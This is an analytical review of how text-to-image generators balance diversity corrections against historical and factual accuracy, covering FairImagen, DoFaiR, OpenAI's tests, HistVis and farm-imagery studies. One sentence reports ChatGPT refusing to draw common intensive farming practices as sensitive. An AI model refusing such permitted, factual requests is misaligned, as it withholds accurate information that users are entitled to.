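Here $\Sigma_X$ describes how the embeddings vary, and each row of $B$ represents one group's typical direction. The first term rewards keeping information, the second penalises keeping information about the groups, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. FairImagen applies the resulting projection to the embedding of each new prompt when generating an image.

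Removing the group information sometimes produced people who looked too neutral, such as a man with feminine features. FairImagen therefore adds back some random variation along the group directions, so that people in individual pictures are more recognisable as men or women.

Fu and colleagues tested FairImagen with Stable Diffusion 3 on 100 professions. Their fairness score is 1 when all groups appear equally often and 0 when only one group appears. For two sexes, the score is twice the share of the less common one. FairImagen raised it from 0.167 to 0.56, which means the less common sex went from about 8% of people to 28%. The score for how well pictures matched their prompts fell slightly, from 0.785 to 0.771, and image quality also fell a little.

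Stronger settings improved the fairness score further but reduced accuracy and quality more. When the method varied both sex and ethnicity in pictures of a chief executive, it also began making unrequested changes to the background and style.

Fu and colleagues also tested a few prompts with historically fixed roles, including "the Pope", "the King of France" and "a middle ages blacksmith". FairImagen's images still showed mostly men. FairPrompt, a comparison method that adds the group to the prompt and generates an equal number of images for each group, produced more images of women. The method that changed the historical roles had therefore also scored highest for gender fairness on the open prompts about modern professions, at 0.732.

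Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that FairImagen adapts to the meaning of the prompt. A simpler explanation is that the encoder links "pope" so firmly with men that a moderate correction cannot overcome the link. If so, FairImagen would also leave some very strong stereotypes in place, because the method cannot distinguish a strong stereotype from a historical fact.

### One rule for every prompt

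These corrections all overshot because they used too little information about the prompt. The prompt "a doctor" leaves ethnicity open while "the Founding Fathers" fixes it, but a rule that applies whenever a prompt mentions a person treats both the same way. A rule that also checks for words such as "white" or "female" will follow explicit requests but still miss implicit ones.

A small calculation shows how badly a simple rule can fail. Suppose a rewriter gives each person in a picture one of seven ethnic labels at random, with equal probability, and the prompt asks for four members of a historical group who all had the same ethnicity. The chance that all four labels are right is

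$$\left(\frac{1}{7}\right)^4=\frac{1}{2401}\approx 0.04\%$$

On average, fewer than one of the four people will have the right label.

A gentler rule also produces mistakes in most pictures. If the rewriter changes each person only a quarter of the time, and the generator otherwise draws the right ethnicity, each person is right with probability $\frac{3}{4}+\frac{1}{4}\times\frac{1}{7}\approx 0.79$. All four are then right in 38% of pictures, and the other 62% contain at least one mistake.

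The original random rule works almost perfectly for an open prompt if variety is the only goal, because all four people receive the same label in only one of every 343 pictures on average. The same rule gives excellent results for "four friends having lunch" and terrible ones for "four signers of the Declaration of Independence".

The viral pictures of Founding Fathers are compatible with a rule of this kind, but they are not evidence that Google used equal probabilities. None of the four men appeared to be white. If Gemini had picked each man's label from seven with equal probability, one of them white, none of the four would have been white 54% of the time. Many other rules would also make that result likely, and people chose which pictures to share.

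OpenAI's tests of DALL·E 3 suggest that developers needed to do more than weaken the correction. The model drew white people in 90% of its pictures of one person, so it varied ethnicity too little when the prompt left it open. When the prompt fixed the demographics, the model still missed the expected attributes 8% of the time. A weaker correction might have prevented some of those errors, but would probably have made the pictures of doctors even more uniform.

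Correction methods benefit from information about the particular prompt, even when it doesn't describe the person. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave correction methods a record of the stereotype that each prompt might evoke. With the right record, the best methods improved a combined score for bias and match to the prompt by up to 9.5 points. When the methods had to find a suitable record themselves, the gain was at most 2.9 points.

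### How strong is the evidence for other causes?

There is good evidence that developers and researchers often measured success mainly on prompts that called for variety. OpenAI's 2022 announcement reported how many more users noticed diverse people, but not whether pictures of historical people were still accurate. FairImagen's settings were tuned on 20 professions, and its main results come from 100 others. Its fairness score would give 0 to a set of pictures showing only male kings of France and 1 to a set in which half the kings were women.

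Historical mistakes also have little effect on the average test score if historical prompts are rare. If one test prompt in 50 refers to people with a fixed ethnicity, a rule that gets every such prompt wrong can still score 98%. OpenAI avoided this problem in 2025 by scoring prompts of this kind separately.

Smith and colleagues found that researchers still have no standard benchmark for methods that reduce bias. They propose measuring bias together with image quality, match to the prompt, performance on new subjects and side effects. Narrow tests can hide overshoot, but the public record does not show which tests OpenAI ran in 2022 or Google ran before launching Gemini's image generation.

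Many methods aim for equal numbers of each group, and Smith and colleagues complain that few papers defend this choice. An alternative is to match real proportions, but this requires choosing a reference population. For nurses, that could be nurses in the user's country or nurses worldwide. For the Founding Fathers, the right population is the Founding Fathers themselves, so matching its proportions would not require variety.

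Matching a population and maximising variety can also be conflicting goals in pictures of the present day. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compared pictures from three generators with US census data, using prompts that named an occupation, a place or a surname. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo produced the widest range of skin tones, but its pictures differed most from the census overall. The extracted DALL·E 3 instructions are evidence that a commercial product aimed for equal shares, at least for a time. It is not known whether Google chose such a target for Gemini.

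Image generators do not reliably follow general instructions about fairness because their text encoders are weak. When Fu and colleagues added instructions such as "Please avoid gender bias" to prompts, the less common sex still made up only about 15% of the people generated. This gives developers a reason to insert blunt words such as "female" instead.

Image generators can produce a stereotype even when the prompt explicitly asks for something else. For each scene, Dai and colleagues wrote one prompt that left an attribute open, one that requested the stereotype and one that requested its opposite. They chose scenes in which the open prompt tended to produce the stereotype, so their results do not describe ordinary prompts. In scenes where all three pictures that Qwen-Image made from the open prompt showed the stereotype, it followed 97% of requests for the stereotype but only 54% of requests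 for the opposite. When Dai and colleagues asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation", every picture they sampled showed a man.

Developers might have responded to this resistance by strengthening their corrections until they worked on the hardest prompts, which would have made them too strong for other prompts. This is conjecture, because no developer has described doing it. A weak encoder is also a poor explanation for Gemini's images of the Founding Fathers. If the leading account is right, a language model had already added the wrong ethnicity to the prompt, and the image generator followed it.

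Google's launch tests may have contained too few historical prompts. That would fit its explanation of the faulty tuning and its later expansion of its evaluation sets, but Google has not published the original tests. If Solana's anonymous sources were right about a warning before launch, at least some people at Google already knew about the problem, and the failure was the decision to launch.

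## How much historical accuracy does a request for diversity cost?

To measure the loss of accuracy, researchers need prompts about the past and a record of who was there. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) built such a test after the Gemini affair, called DoFaiR ("DemOgraphic FActualIty Representation"), and described it in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. They could not run it on Gemini, because Google had stopped it from drawing people, so they tested DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0. Both drew historical groups less accurately when the prompt included a request for diversity, but DALL·E 3 often added people who would not have been there even without such a request.

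### How DoFaiR works

Each of DoFaiR's 756 entries pairs a historical event with a group of people who took part in it. Race is tested in 600 entries and gender in 156. Wan and colleagues asked GPT-4o for ten famous events from a given period and part of the world in which most participants were, for example, Black or East Asian. GPT-4o also named three groups of participants for each event. The events date from 1700 onwards, and the race entries are split equally between Africa, Asia, Europe, North America, South America and Australia.

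GPT-4o then wrote search queries about the participants, and a program retrieved passages from Wikipedia. GPT-4o used these passages to label which races and genders were involved in each group and which were dominant. The labels list an average of 2.3 racial categories per group, so a racially diverse picture of many of these events is accurate.

Two student volunteers checked 130 of the entries and accepted about 93% of the labels. They agreed with each other on every race label. But they could see GPT-4o's answer and the passages it cited, which made agreement easier than if each had worked out the answer alone.

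For each entry, Wan and colleagues asked the generator to draw the faces of "representative people" from the group. They then repeated the request with each of two phrases from earlier research on bias. One specified people "from diverse racial groups" (or gender groups). The other added the condition that anyone could belong to the group "irrespective of their skin color or races". The program FairFace detected the faces in each picture and sorted them into seven racial categories and two genders.

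### Scoring a picture

In an invented example, the five signers of a treaty were all white, but a generator draws three white signers, one Black and one East Asian. DoFaiR gives this picture four scores.

The first is dominant demographic accuracy, the share of the seven racial categories for which the picture and the label match on whether the category is dominant. White people are the dominant group in both, so all seven categories match and the score is 7/7, or 100%.

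Involved demographic accuracy is calculated the same way, but for which groups appear at all. The picture correctly includes white people and leaves out four other groups, but it is wrong about Black and East Asian people, so it scores 5/7, or 71%.

The involved demographic F1 score uses the same information but combines two scores, one for the groups that should appear and one for those that should not. In this example, they are 0.5 and 0.8. The published formula adds them, which would give 1.3, or 130%, but all the reported scores are below 100%, so Wan and colleagues presumably took some kind of average. A plain average gives 65%.

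The fourth measure, factual diversity divergence, is easier to remember as excess diversity:

$$\frac{\text{groups shown}-\text{groups really involved}}{\text{possible groups}}=\frac{3-1}{7}\approx 28.6\%$$

The best score is zero, and a negative score means that the picture shows too few groups.

Some of these measures give surprisingly good scores to inaccurate pictures. If the generator had drawn five Black signers, the picture would still have scored 71% on both accuracy measures, because it would have correctly left out the five groups that are also absent from the label. Its excess diversity would have been zero, the best possible score, because it would have shown the right number of groups, even though the group was wrong. Too many groups in one picture can also cancel out too few in another when the scores are averaged.

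### What the diversity wording changed

These are the race results for DALL·E 3. The last two rows are calculated from the published scores.

| | Original prompt | "from diverse racial groups" | "irrespective of their skin color or races" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant demographic accuracy | 77.38% | 72.29% | 72.15% |
| Involved demographic accuracy | 64.90% | 56.63% | 56.39% |
| Involved demographic F1 | 60.03% | 51.94% | 51.62% |
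| Excess diversity | 18.98% | 28.44% | 31.01% |
| Groups wrongly shown, per picture | 1.89 | 2.51 | 2.61 |
| Groups wrongly left out, per picture | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.44 |

Both phrases lowered the accuracy on involved groups by more than eight percentage points. The last two rows give a clearer idea of what this means for a picture. If $f$ is the average number of groups wrongly shown and $m$ the average number wrongly left out, then

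$$f+m=7\,(1-\text{involved accuracy}),\qquad f-m=7\times\text{excess diversity}$$

Solving these gives 1.89 wrongly shown groups for the original prompt. The diversity wording added another 0.6 or 0.7. So DALL·E 3 would have wrongly shown about three-quarters as many groups if the prompt hadn't asked for diversity. The wording also slightly reduced the number of groups wrongly left out.

The original prompt's 64.90% is a poor score. According to DoFaiR's published label counts, white people were involved in 383 of the 600 race entries. A generator that drew only white people for every event worldwide would therefore score about 72% for involved accuracy, higher than any race result in the study. Its excess diversity would be about −18%, which would reveal the problem. Involved accuracy is useful for comparing two versions of a prompt, but a high score alone does not show that a generator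 uses historical knowledge.

Wan and colleagues also compared pictures of the same event with and without the diversity wording. The wording made the picture more varied in 54.7% of the race entries, and accuracy on the groups involved fell in 63.8% of those, or about 35% of all race entries. In the rest of the more varied pictures, accuracy stayed the same or rose, as it would if the wording added people from a group that had taken part. Some of these changes must be due to chance, since two pictures from the same prompt also differ. Wan and colleagues do not report how much, but chance alone is unlikely to lower an average over 600 entries by eight points.

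Stable Diffusion changed less. Its accuracy on the racial groups involved fell from 63.70% to 58.56% with the first phrase and to 60.79% with the second. It may have responded weakly to the wording, as Stable Diffusion 3 did when Fu and colleagues prompted it to avoid gender bias.

### Problems with the gender results and the headline figures

The gender results are less reliable. For the phrase "from diverse gender groups", the four scores for DALL·E 3 are identical to those for Stable Diffusion, to two decimal places: 81.12%, 71.68%, 62.70% and 21.33%. Two generators are very unlikely to match like this, so one row is probably a copy of the other. It is unclear which model the numbers belong to.

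The label counts for gender also look wrong. They show 158 entries involving men, but there are only 156 entries in total. If the counts are roughly right, groups included an average of 1.74 of the two genders. The highest possible excess diversity would then be about 13%, for a generator that drew both men and women every time. Yet five of the six gender scores for the two models, with and without diversity wording, are above 13%. Unless many pictures dropped out of the calculation, either the counts or the scores are wrong.

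This matters because the gender results drive the study's most striking number. In their introduction, Wan and colleagues report that diversity wording increased the divergence from real levels of diversity by 181.66% on average. The figure is the mean of four relative increases, all for DALL·E 3:

| | Excess diversity before | After | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, "from diverse racial groups" | 18.98% | 28.44% | 49.8% |
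| Race, "irrespective of…" | 18.98% | 31.01% | 63.4% |
| Gender, "from diverse gender groups" | 5.22% | 21.33% | 308.6% |
| Gender, "irrespective of…" | 5.22% | 21.13% | 304.8% |

The two relative increases for gender are very large mainly because the starting value was close to zero. In percentage points, excess diversity rose by 16 for gender and by 9 to 12 for race, a much smaller difference than the one between the relative increases. One of the gender figures also comes from the suspicious row. The average relative increase for race alone is 57%.

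Wan and colleagues also report that accuracy fell by 11.03%. Averaging the relative falls in involved accuracy in the same way gives 11.35%. The published number may be a slip, because it matches only one of the four results, the one for gender with the "irrespective of" phrase. The difference is trivial, but readers could mistake either number for the average fall in percentage points, which was eight.

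### Did DALL·E 3 make mistakes or follow instructions?

When a prompt specifies people "from diverse racial groups" and the generator draws them, it has followed the prompt, but DoFaiR counts this as an error if the real group was less diverse. The second phrase is even more awkward because it can be read as a request to imagine an event that anyone could have joined. On that reading, the picture would not be inaccurate in the way Gemini's soldiers were, because the prompt, like "the Founding Fathers as women", is a request for something that never happened.

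In a commercial product, however, the provider may add the request for diversity without telling the user, who may have asked only for the signers of a treaty. DoFaiR is a good test of how such hidden wording affects historical pictures, but it cannot show how often products add it or how a smarter intervention would perform. Wan and colleagues do propose one that looks up the historical facts first.

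The original prompt may also have contained diversity wording. Wan and colleagues used DALL·E 3 with its default settings, and Baum and Villasenor found that OpenAI's prompt rewriter for that generator sometimes added the word "diverse" to prompts that didn't ask for it. If it did so with the prompts in DoFaiR, the study compared some diversity wording with more of it, and the true loss of accuracy would be greater than eight points.

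The classifier could also account for part of the poor baseline. FairFace has no category for Native Americans or Aboriginal Australians, although half of the race entries come from the Americas and Australia. It would have to assign the man in the headdress in Gemini's depiction of the Founding Fathers to another group.

FairFace's mistakes also add up, because a single face is enough for a group to count as present. Suppose that it misreads one face in ten. In a picture of eight people from the same group, the chance that it misreads at least one is

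$$1-0.9^8\approx 57\%$$

and each misread face can make an accurate picture look too diverse. This affects pictures with and without diversity wording, so it casts more doubt on the baseline than on the difference between them.

DoFaiR's labels are uncertain for large groups. Wikipedia might mention the main nationalities in an army but not every minority that served in it, and DoFaiR would then penalise a picture that correctly included the unmentioned minorities. *Synthetic History* (2025), which tested how generators depict everyday activities in past periods, also used a language model to estimate who took part, but treated the estimates only as a rough guide for finding large errors. DoFaiR's task is easier because it covers named events, which are more likely to have written records.

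### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

*Agonistic Image Generation* (2025), a study in which people tried different ways of generating images, calls it "overly restrictive" to assume that every gain in diversity reduces accuracy, as the phrase "factuality tax" suggests. Many participants did worry that diversity would conflict with the facts, but one thought an image of a diverse crowd worshipping Jesus was true to life. In a case involving the suffragette movement, an added picture showed other parts of a complicated history without hiding the racism in it. DoFaiR's own labels support this objection, since the average group in its race entries included more than two racial categories.

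Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FACT-OR-FAIR*, prove a trade-off between their measures of factual accuracy and fairness, which suggests that some conflict is inevitable. For example, if 90% of the people in an occupation are men, a set of pictures cannot both match that share and show equal numbers of men and women.

However, this applies to a single prompt, and a system does not need to treat every prompt the same way. Huang and colleagues separate "objective" queries, which test knowledge of the world, from "subjective" ones, where a model should not assume that an individual fits the statistics for a group. A system that can tell these apart could be accurate on the first and varied on the second. DALL·E 3 stood out among the image generators in their tests, so its poor results on DoFaiR depend on what that benchmark measures.

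### OpenAI's test of prompts with a fixed answer

In March 2025, OpenAI published results from a test of what it called "ahistorical and unrealistic bias". The test looks for changes to people's race or other attributes that the user did not ask for and would not want. Its prompts imply people's demographics without stating them, as "The founding fathers" does. An automated check found the expected attributes in 92% of DALL·E 3's pictures and 97% of GPT-4o's.

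This test avoids the main objection to DoFaiR because its prompts do not ask for diversity. A generator that diversifies the Founding Fathers is therefore making a mistake rather than following an instruction. DALL·E 3 did far better on this test than on DoFaiR, but the results are compatible because OpenAI chose groups whose members all share the expected attributes, while DoFaiR includes many mixed groups.

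OpenAI considers the test "saturated", meaning that GPT-4o does too well for it to be useful for measuring further progress. The published account gives two example prompts but omits the rest, the total number of prompts, the accuracy of the automated check, and how the score treats refusals. A score of 97% could come from occasional mistakes on every prompt, or from one prompt in 33 that always goes wrong. The second would be much worse for anyone interested in that prompt's subject.

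The second example is "A stereotypical Indian person", which is not historical. The correct image for this prompt is one that fits the stereotype, so a generator with strong stereotypes would do well. OpenAI combines both kinds of prompt in one score, so its results do not show how GPT-4o did on historical prompts alone.

A high score might also reflect a generator's defaults rather than its knowledge of history. A generator that draws mostly white people when the prompt doesn't specify race, as DALL·E 3 did, would usually draw white Founding Fathers even if it had learned nothing about them. To rule this out, a test needs plenty of historical groups whose race differs from the generator's default, such as the court of the Mali Empire.

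OpenAI's results are evidence against a fixed trade-off between diversity and historical accuracy. GPT-4o produced more varied images than DALL·E 3 when the prompt allowed variety, and more accurate images when it did not. This shows that a company can improve both, though the two systems differ in too many ways to tell which change was responsible.

### What is known about generators in 2026

OpenAI's system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026 and Images 2.5 in September include no results from this test or any other test of historical accuracy. GPT-4o's 97% is therefore the most recent of these scores, although OpenAI has since replaced that system several times. OpenAI does not explain the omission, but one possible reason is that GPT-4o's score left little room for improvement.

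Outside tests of newer generators do not fill the gap. Balestri, in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, tested GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image on prompts such as "a person", not on historical subjects. Both drew white people almost every time, so neither product was probably adding random ethnicities to every prompt, as people suspected Gemini of doing in 2024. The results do not show whether the generators would draw a Mughal emperor correctly, or what would happen if a user or a hidden rewriter asked for diversity.

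*FAGER* (2026) tests historical facts, along with science, products and cultural subjects. Google's Nano Banana Pro scored between 82 and 91 out of 100 on the paper's sets of prompts. But the test measures factual accuracy in general, and does not compare pictures from prompts with and without diversity wording.

Repeating DoFaiR on current generators would be a good start, since many of them follow instructions better than Stable Diffusion 2.0 did. A blanket request for diversity could now reduce accuracy more, because a generator that reliably follows "from diverse racial groups" will apply it to the Founding Fathers too, or it could reduce accuracy less, if the system has learned enough history to detect that the phrase does not fit. A new test would also need to count the opposite mistake, drawing the same kind of person when the prompt leaves the choice open. *Beyond Overcorrection*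 introduced a benchmark for both mistakes in 2025, and its cases where the choice is not open include a maharaja and a pope.

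## How well do generators depict the past and other facts?

Generators make historical errors even without the diversity wording that Wan and colleagues added to prompts. They put modern objects in old settings. A prompt rewriter can also introduce factual errors about things other than people.

### Everyday life in ten periods

For *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić generated 30,000 pictures, a collection they call HistVis. Every prompt described one person doing something in a given period, such as "A person listening to music in the 17th century". The 1,000 prompts combined 100 activities that people have always done, including farming and travelling, with ten periods: the five centuries from the 17th to the 21st, and the 1910s, 1930s, 1950s, 1970s and 1990s. Three open models, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 Schnell, each generated ten pictures per prompt. The prompts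 did not mention race, sex or diversity, and the researchers ran the models on their own hardware, so no provider could have added such words by rewriting the prompts.

Each model had a default style for most periods. A classifier trained on artworks sorted the pictures into drawings, engravings, illustrations, paintings, and colour or black-and-white photographs. It classed 93% of SDXL's pictures of the 17th century as engravings, while the other two models mostly produced paintings (86% and 88%). For the 1910s, 73% to 82% of each model's pictures looked like black-and-white photographs. For the 1990s, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 produced almost only colour photographs.

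De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić acknowledge that depicting a period in a particular style is not a factual error. Photography did not exist in the 17th century, so an engraving is arguably more authentic than a photorealistic image. But a model's default style can override what the user asks for. When they asked SDXL for photorealism and discouraged black and white, 83% of its 17th-century pictures were still engravings. Under the same instructions, its usual style for the 1910s changed from black-and-white photography to painting, which they had not requested.

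Modern objects in old settings are clearer mistakes. The HistVis pictures include headphones in the 18th century, a laptop in the 1930s and a smartphone in the 1950s. To find such objects automatically, GPT-4o listed things that a generator might wrongly include for each prompt and wrote a yes-or-no question about each. For the person listening to music in the 18th century, it suggested audio devices, and the question was whether the person was using something like headphones or a smartphone. Three models that can read images (GPT-4o, LLaMA 3.2 and Qwen2.5-VL) then answered the questions for each picture, and the majority answer counted.

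Stable Diffusion 3 did worst, with the method flagging 20% of its 19th-century pictures and 25% of its 1930s pictures. Across the three models, wrong clothing was the most common problem. Audio devices and ironing equipment were rarer, but they almost always appeared where GPT-4o had suggested them as a risk. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić conclude that the models often respond more to the activity than to the period. This makes sense if most training pictures of people listening to music show modern people.

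The percentages are rough. In a test on 1,800 pictures from Stable Diffusion 3, the method agreed with human judges 75% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-4o alone. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often the judges saw an anachronism. If they saw one in a quarter of the pictures, a program that never reported any would also have agreed with them 75% of the time. If the method flags 25% of a set of pictures and disagrees with the judges about 25%, the judges could have seen anachronisms in anywhere from none of the pictures, if every disagreement is a false alarm, to half of them, if every disagreement is a miss.

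The human judgements also have weaknesses. The judges were members of the public, not historians. After removing unreliable responses, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić had 2,040 judgements, or just over one per picture, so either the "majority vote" was often one person's opinion or many pictures were left out of the analysis. The method can also miss anachronisms that GPT-4o did not suggest. The examples clearly show that these models make such mistakes, but the 20% and 25% figures could be much too high or too low.

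### Who was farming in the 18th century?

HistVis also compares the people in the pictures with GPT-4o's estimates of who plausibly did each activity. By this standard, FLUX.1 drew too many men, even for cooking and dining, which GPT-4o estimated were done mostly by women until the 20th century. But for education in the 17th and 18th centuries, FLUX.1 drew mostly women where GPT-4o estimated mostly men. All three models generally drew too many white people, although the share of other groups peaked suddenly in pictures of religion and agriculture.

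These estimates are a weak standard for race because the prompts do not name a country. The racial makeup of 18th-century farmers differed between countries such as China and France, and the prompt does not specify which country to depict. A generator could use the worldwide average, but a picture of a French farmer would not be inaccurate.

The researchers checked the estimates against historical statistics for only three of the 20 categories of activity (education, agriculture and work), using data that began in the 19th century. GPT-4o was off by an average of 4.64 percentage points, the smallest error of four language models. But the statistics did not record race, so the researchers used continents instead. The check did not test the racial estimates or any estimates for the 17th and 18th centuries. A language model may also have learned some of the same stereotypes as an image generator,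 so the two could agree and both be wrong.

Rough estimates like these can still reveal large discrepancies. The mostly female classrooms in the generated images of the 17th century are probably a real error, since girls had much less access to formal schooling then. A difference of a few percentage points in the share of white farmers means very little.

The three models date from 2023 and 2024, so HistVis is a poor guide to the commercial systems of late 2026. A newer test, *AnachroBench* (2026), measures whether models can recognise anachronisms, not how often generators produce them, so it doesn't show how accurate the newer generators are. Its pictures come from eight countries between 1870 and 1929, with added objects invented or widely adopted only after 1930. It leaves out harder cases, such as an invention that had reached one country but not another by the date of the picture.

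### How a prompt rewriter put cows out to pasture

The mistakes in HistVis came from models without a rewriter. With DALL·E 3, researchers can separate the rewriter's mistakes from the generator's. Sheng, Tuyttens and von Keyserlingk (2025), in *The erasure of intensive livestock farming in text-to-image generative AI*, used DALL·E 3 to draw dairy and pig farms. In industrialised countries, most of these farms keep their animals indoors.

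The researchers used three wordings: "A dairy farm", "A typical dairy farm", and a request for a picture that "accurately represents the reality of what most dairy farms look like". They repeated each wording for pig farms, with and without the name of a country. They then sent every prompt again with an instruction that OpenAI suggests for limiting rewriting, to add no detail and use the prompt as it is. This made 48 prompts, and DALL·E 3 drew 100 pictures for each. GPT-4o labeled the 4,800 pictures as outdoor, indoor or unclear, and one of the researchers reviewed them all and corrected 4.8% of the labels.

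With prompt rewriting on, every picture for "A dairy farm" showed cows on pasture, and 99% of the pig pictures showed pigs outdoors. One rewritten prompt described "a vast field of lush, green grass under a clear blue sky". When the researchers blocked the rewriting, 60% of the dairy pictures showed cows indoors, and 96% of the pig pictures showed pigs indoors behind metal railings on concrete floors. So the generator could depict indoor farms, but the rewritten prompts described a different scene.

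Asking for an accurate picture did little to help, as 94% of those pictures still showed cows on pasture and 91% showed pigs outdoors. Adding an instruction not to rewrite the prompt did not prevent rewriting for this wording, although the rewritten prompts were simpler and the shares fell to 77% for cows and 81% for pigs. The experiment therefore cannot show what the generator would have drawn from the unrewritten request for accuracy, which was the wording that asked most clearly for the truth.

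When prompts named a country, the generator was not always more accurate without prompt rewriting. The table gives the share of dairy pictures that showed access to pasture when Sheng and colleagues blocked rewriting.

| | "A dairy farm in…" | "A typical dairy farm in…" | Real access to pasture |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4% | 10% | under 3% of lactating cows |
| Germany | 6% | 15% | 50% in 2012, with a projected fall to 5% by 2025 |
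| New Zealand | 29% | 57% | 99% |

With rewriting on, 90% to 100% of the dairy pictures for each of the three countries showed pasture. That was badly wrong for the United States but almost exactly right for New Zealand, where the generator without rewriting showed far too many cows indoors. The rewriter made much the same mistake as the diversity rules that gave every group a varied cast. It applied one idea of a farm to every country, so the pictures were accurate only where the facts happened to match.

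The comparison with real statistics is approximate, because a picture shows one moment and many European cows graze for only part of the year. Even the indoor pictures were flattering, with clean, healthy animals and pigs that had curly tails, which many farms remove.

Sheng and colleagues call the rewriting "disinformation", which they define as deliberate, but say they can only speculate about its cause without OpenAI's full instructions to the rewriter. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4, which did the rewriting, filled in a short prompt with details common in writing about dairy farms, much of which is for children or advertisements. OpenAI might not have noticed the result. Of the 93 prompts involving cattle in a published set it used to evaluate DALL·E 3, 58 described pastoral scenes and only six described cows in indoor pens.

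Content rules may also have kept some facts about farming out of the images. The paper gives examples of ChatGPT refusing to draw common intensive farming practices because it classed them as sensitive.

IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Image Generator Hides Factory Farm Reality With Romanticised Pasture Scenes* (2026) drew new attention to the study in November 2026, after OpenAI had replaced DALL·E 3. The article leads with the 94% figure, which applies only to the dairy pictures for the "reality" wording. It is unknown whether OpenAI's current generators still tend to show pasture.

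### What current generators know

Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 test whether generators can apply facts that the prompt leaves out. *KnowVis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "a convex lens converges parallel light rays", where the picture has to show the rays bending correctly. Its main test has 1,622 prompts about science, mathematics, and human civilisation and society. A picture passes only if every required detail is correct.

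Google's Nano Banana 2 did best of the ten generators in this test. Midjourney V7 was among the weakest, although people rated its pictures highly for beauty. In general, the generators were better at including the right objects than at showing how they relate to each other or labelling them correctly. Yu and colleagues work for the company behind the Kling image generator, but Kling Image 3.0 Omni also ranked near the bottom.

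The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, might favour Nano Banana 2 because both are Google models, but the top three stayed in the same order when OpenAI's GPT 5.5 was the judge. A bigger concern is that Gemini missed about a fifth of the errors that people found, so the pass rates may be too high.

Scores depend heavily on how hard the prompts are. In *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) cite a score of 74.6% for OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 on GenExam, a benchmark of academic subjects that include history, music and biology. The same generator scored 5.4% on the world-knowledge part of their own benchmark, which they designed to be as hard as possible. For both figures, a picture counts as correct only if it satisfies every requirement.

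Topics of the GenOlympiad prompts in this category include national flags, the time difference between two countries and the current air quality. The table shows some of the results.

| System | Everything correct | With partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, writing code that draws the picture | 27.5 | 46.9 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, with prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.8 | 36.2 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 13.9 | 27.0 |
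| Nano Banana Pro | 10.5 | 29.5 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 6.8 | 24.1 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 5.4 | 17.2 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 2.9 | 15.1 |

The test used the Sunburst version of GPT-Image-2.5, which Willison (2026), in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, considers the stronger of the two that OpenAI offers. OpenAI's generators improved with each of these releases, but the highest score in the table belongs to GPT-6 Astra, a chat model that wrote a web page whose code drew the picture. It had internet access, a large advantage on a question about today's air quality, and its pictures were less attractive.

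These scores are slightly out of date. Google moved its Pics app to Nano Banana 2.1 in November 2026 (Gangwar, 2026, *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text*). In December it announced another model, which Alessio and Segaran (2026), in *Nano Banana 3 brings precise creative control to your images*, present mainly as an improvement in editing. The benchmarks also mix history with many other subjects, so a generator's score for lenses and flags is only indirect evidence of how it would draw a 1930s street.

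### Finding the facts before drawing

A system can get facts from a language model's training, from reasoning about the request or from the web. By 2025, some evidence suggested that building image generation into a chat model helps. *World-To-Image* (2025) describes a benchmark, WorldGenBench, on which GPT-4o reasoned better about cultural and factual prompts than diffusion models did.

To test how much supplying the facts helps a generator, Yu and colleagues rewrote 240 of their prompts to state the relevant facts as direct visual instructions, and the pass rate rose from 27.1% to 40.8%. About four-fifths of the failures remained even though the generator no longer had to supply the facts, so many mistakes probably come from misreading instructions or drawing badly. The two sets of prompts also differed in other ways, and Yu and colleagues treat the result as preliminary.

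The most striking result in that experiment deserves little weight. The pass rate doubled from 33.3% to 66.7% for prompts that required the generator to recall an unstated fact, the kind most like "the Founding Fathers". But the published percentages imply that there were only three such prompts, so only one more picture passed.

The quality of the rewriter matters too. In Hu and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 Sol raised GPT-Image-2.5's world-knowledge score from 6.8 to 17.8, while PromptEnhancer, a smaller model built to rewrite prompts, left it at 6.8. The rewriter that put American cows on pasture added plenty of wrong detail.

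OpenAI's thinking mode, introduced with ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, does this research automatically. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* reports that the system can also verify its output, but does not explain what this verification covers. At launch, only paying subscribers could use thinking mode. Free users got the same generator without web search, and its knowledge ended in December 2025. That cutoff should not matter for the 18th century, but free users also could not look up a uniform or a building that the model had learned badly. The OpenAI system card gives no figure for how much thinking mode improves factual accuracy.

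Google's image models belong to its Gemini family, so they too can draw on a chat model's knowledge. *Gen-Searcher* (2026) found that one of them, Nano Banana Pro, still got fine visual details wrong, and attributed the errors to the model's inability to search for reference pictures. A written description of a medal or a machine often leaves out details that a photograph would show.

Outside researchers have built search agents to supply those photographs. Li, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild*, tested several of them on 500 prompts about things in the news in July 2026, such as new products and sports kits. They kept only subjects for which at least half of the image search results showed the wrong thing. For example, a search for a football club's new shirt also returns last season's shirt.

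Without an agent, Nano Banana 2 scored 34.9 out of 100, GPT-Image-2 26.4 and Nano Banana Pro 26.1. The scores mostly reflect how well the picture matched a verified photograph of the subject. The best existing agent, which used GPT-6 Astra, raised Nano Banana Pro's score to 47.6, but it found a correct reference picture for only about half the prompts.

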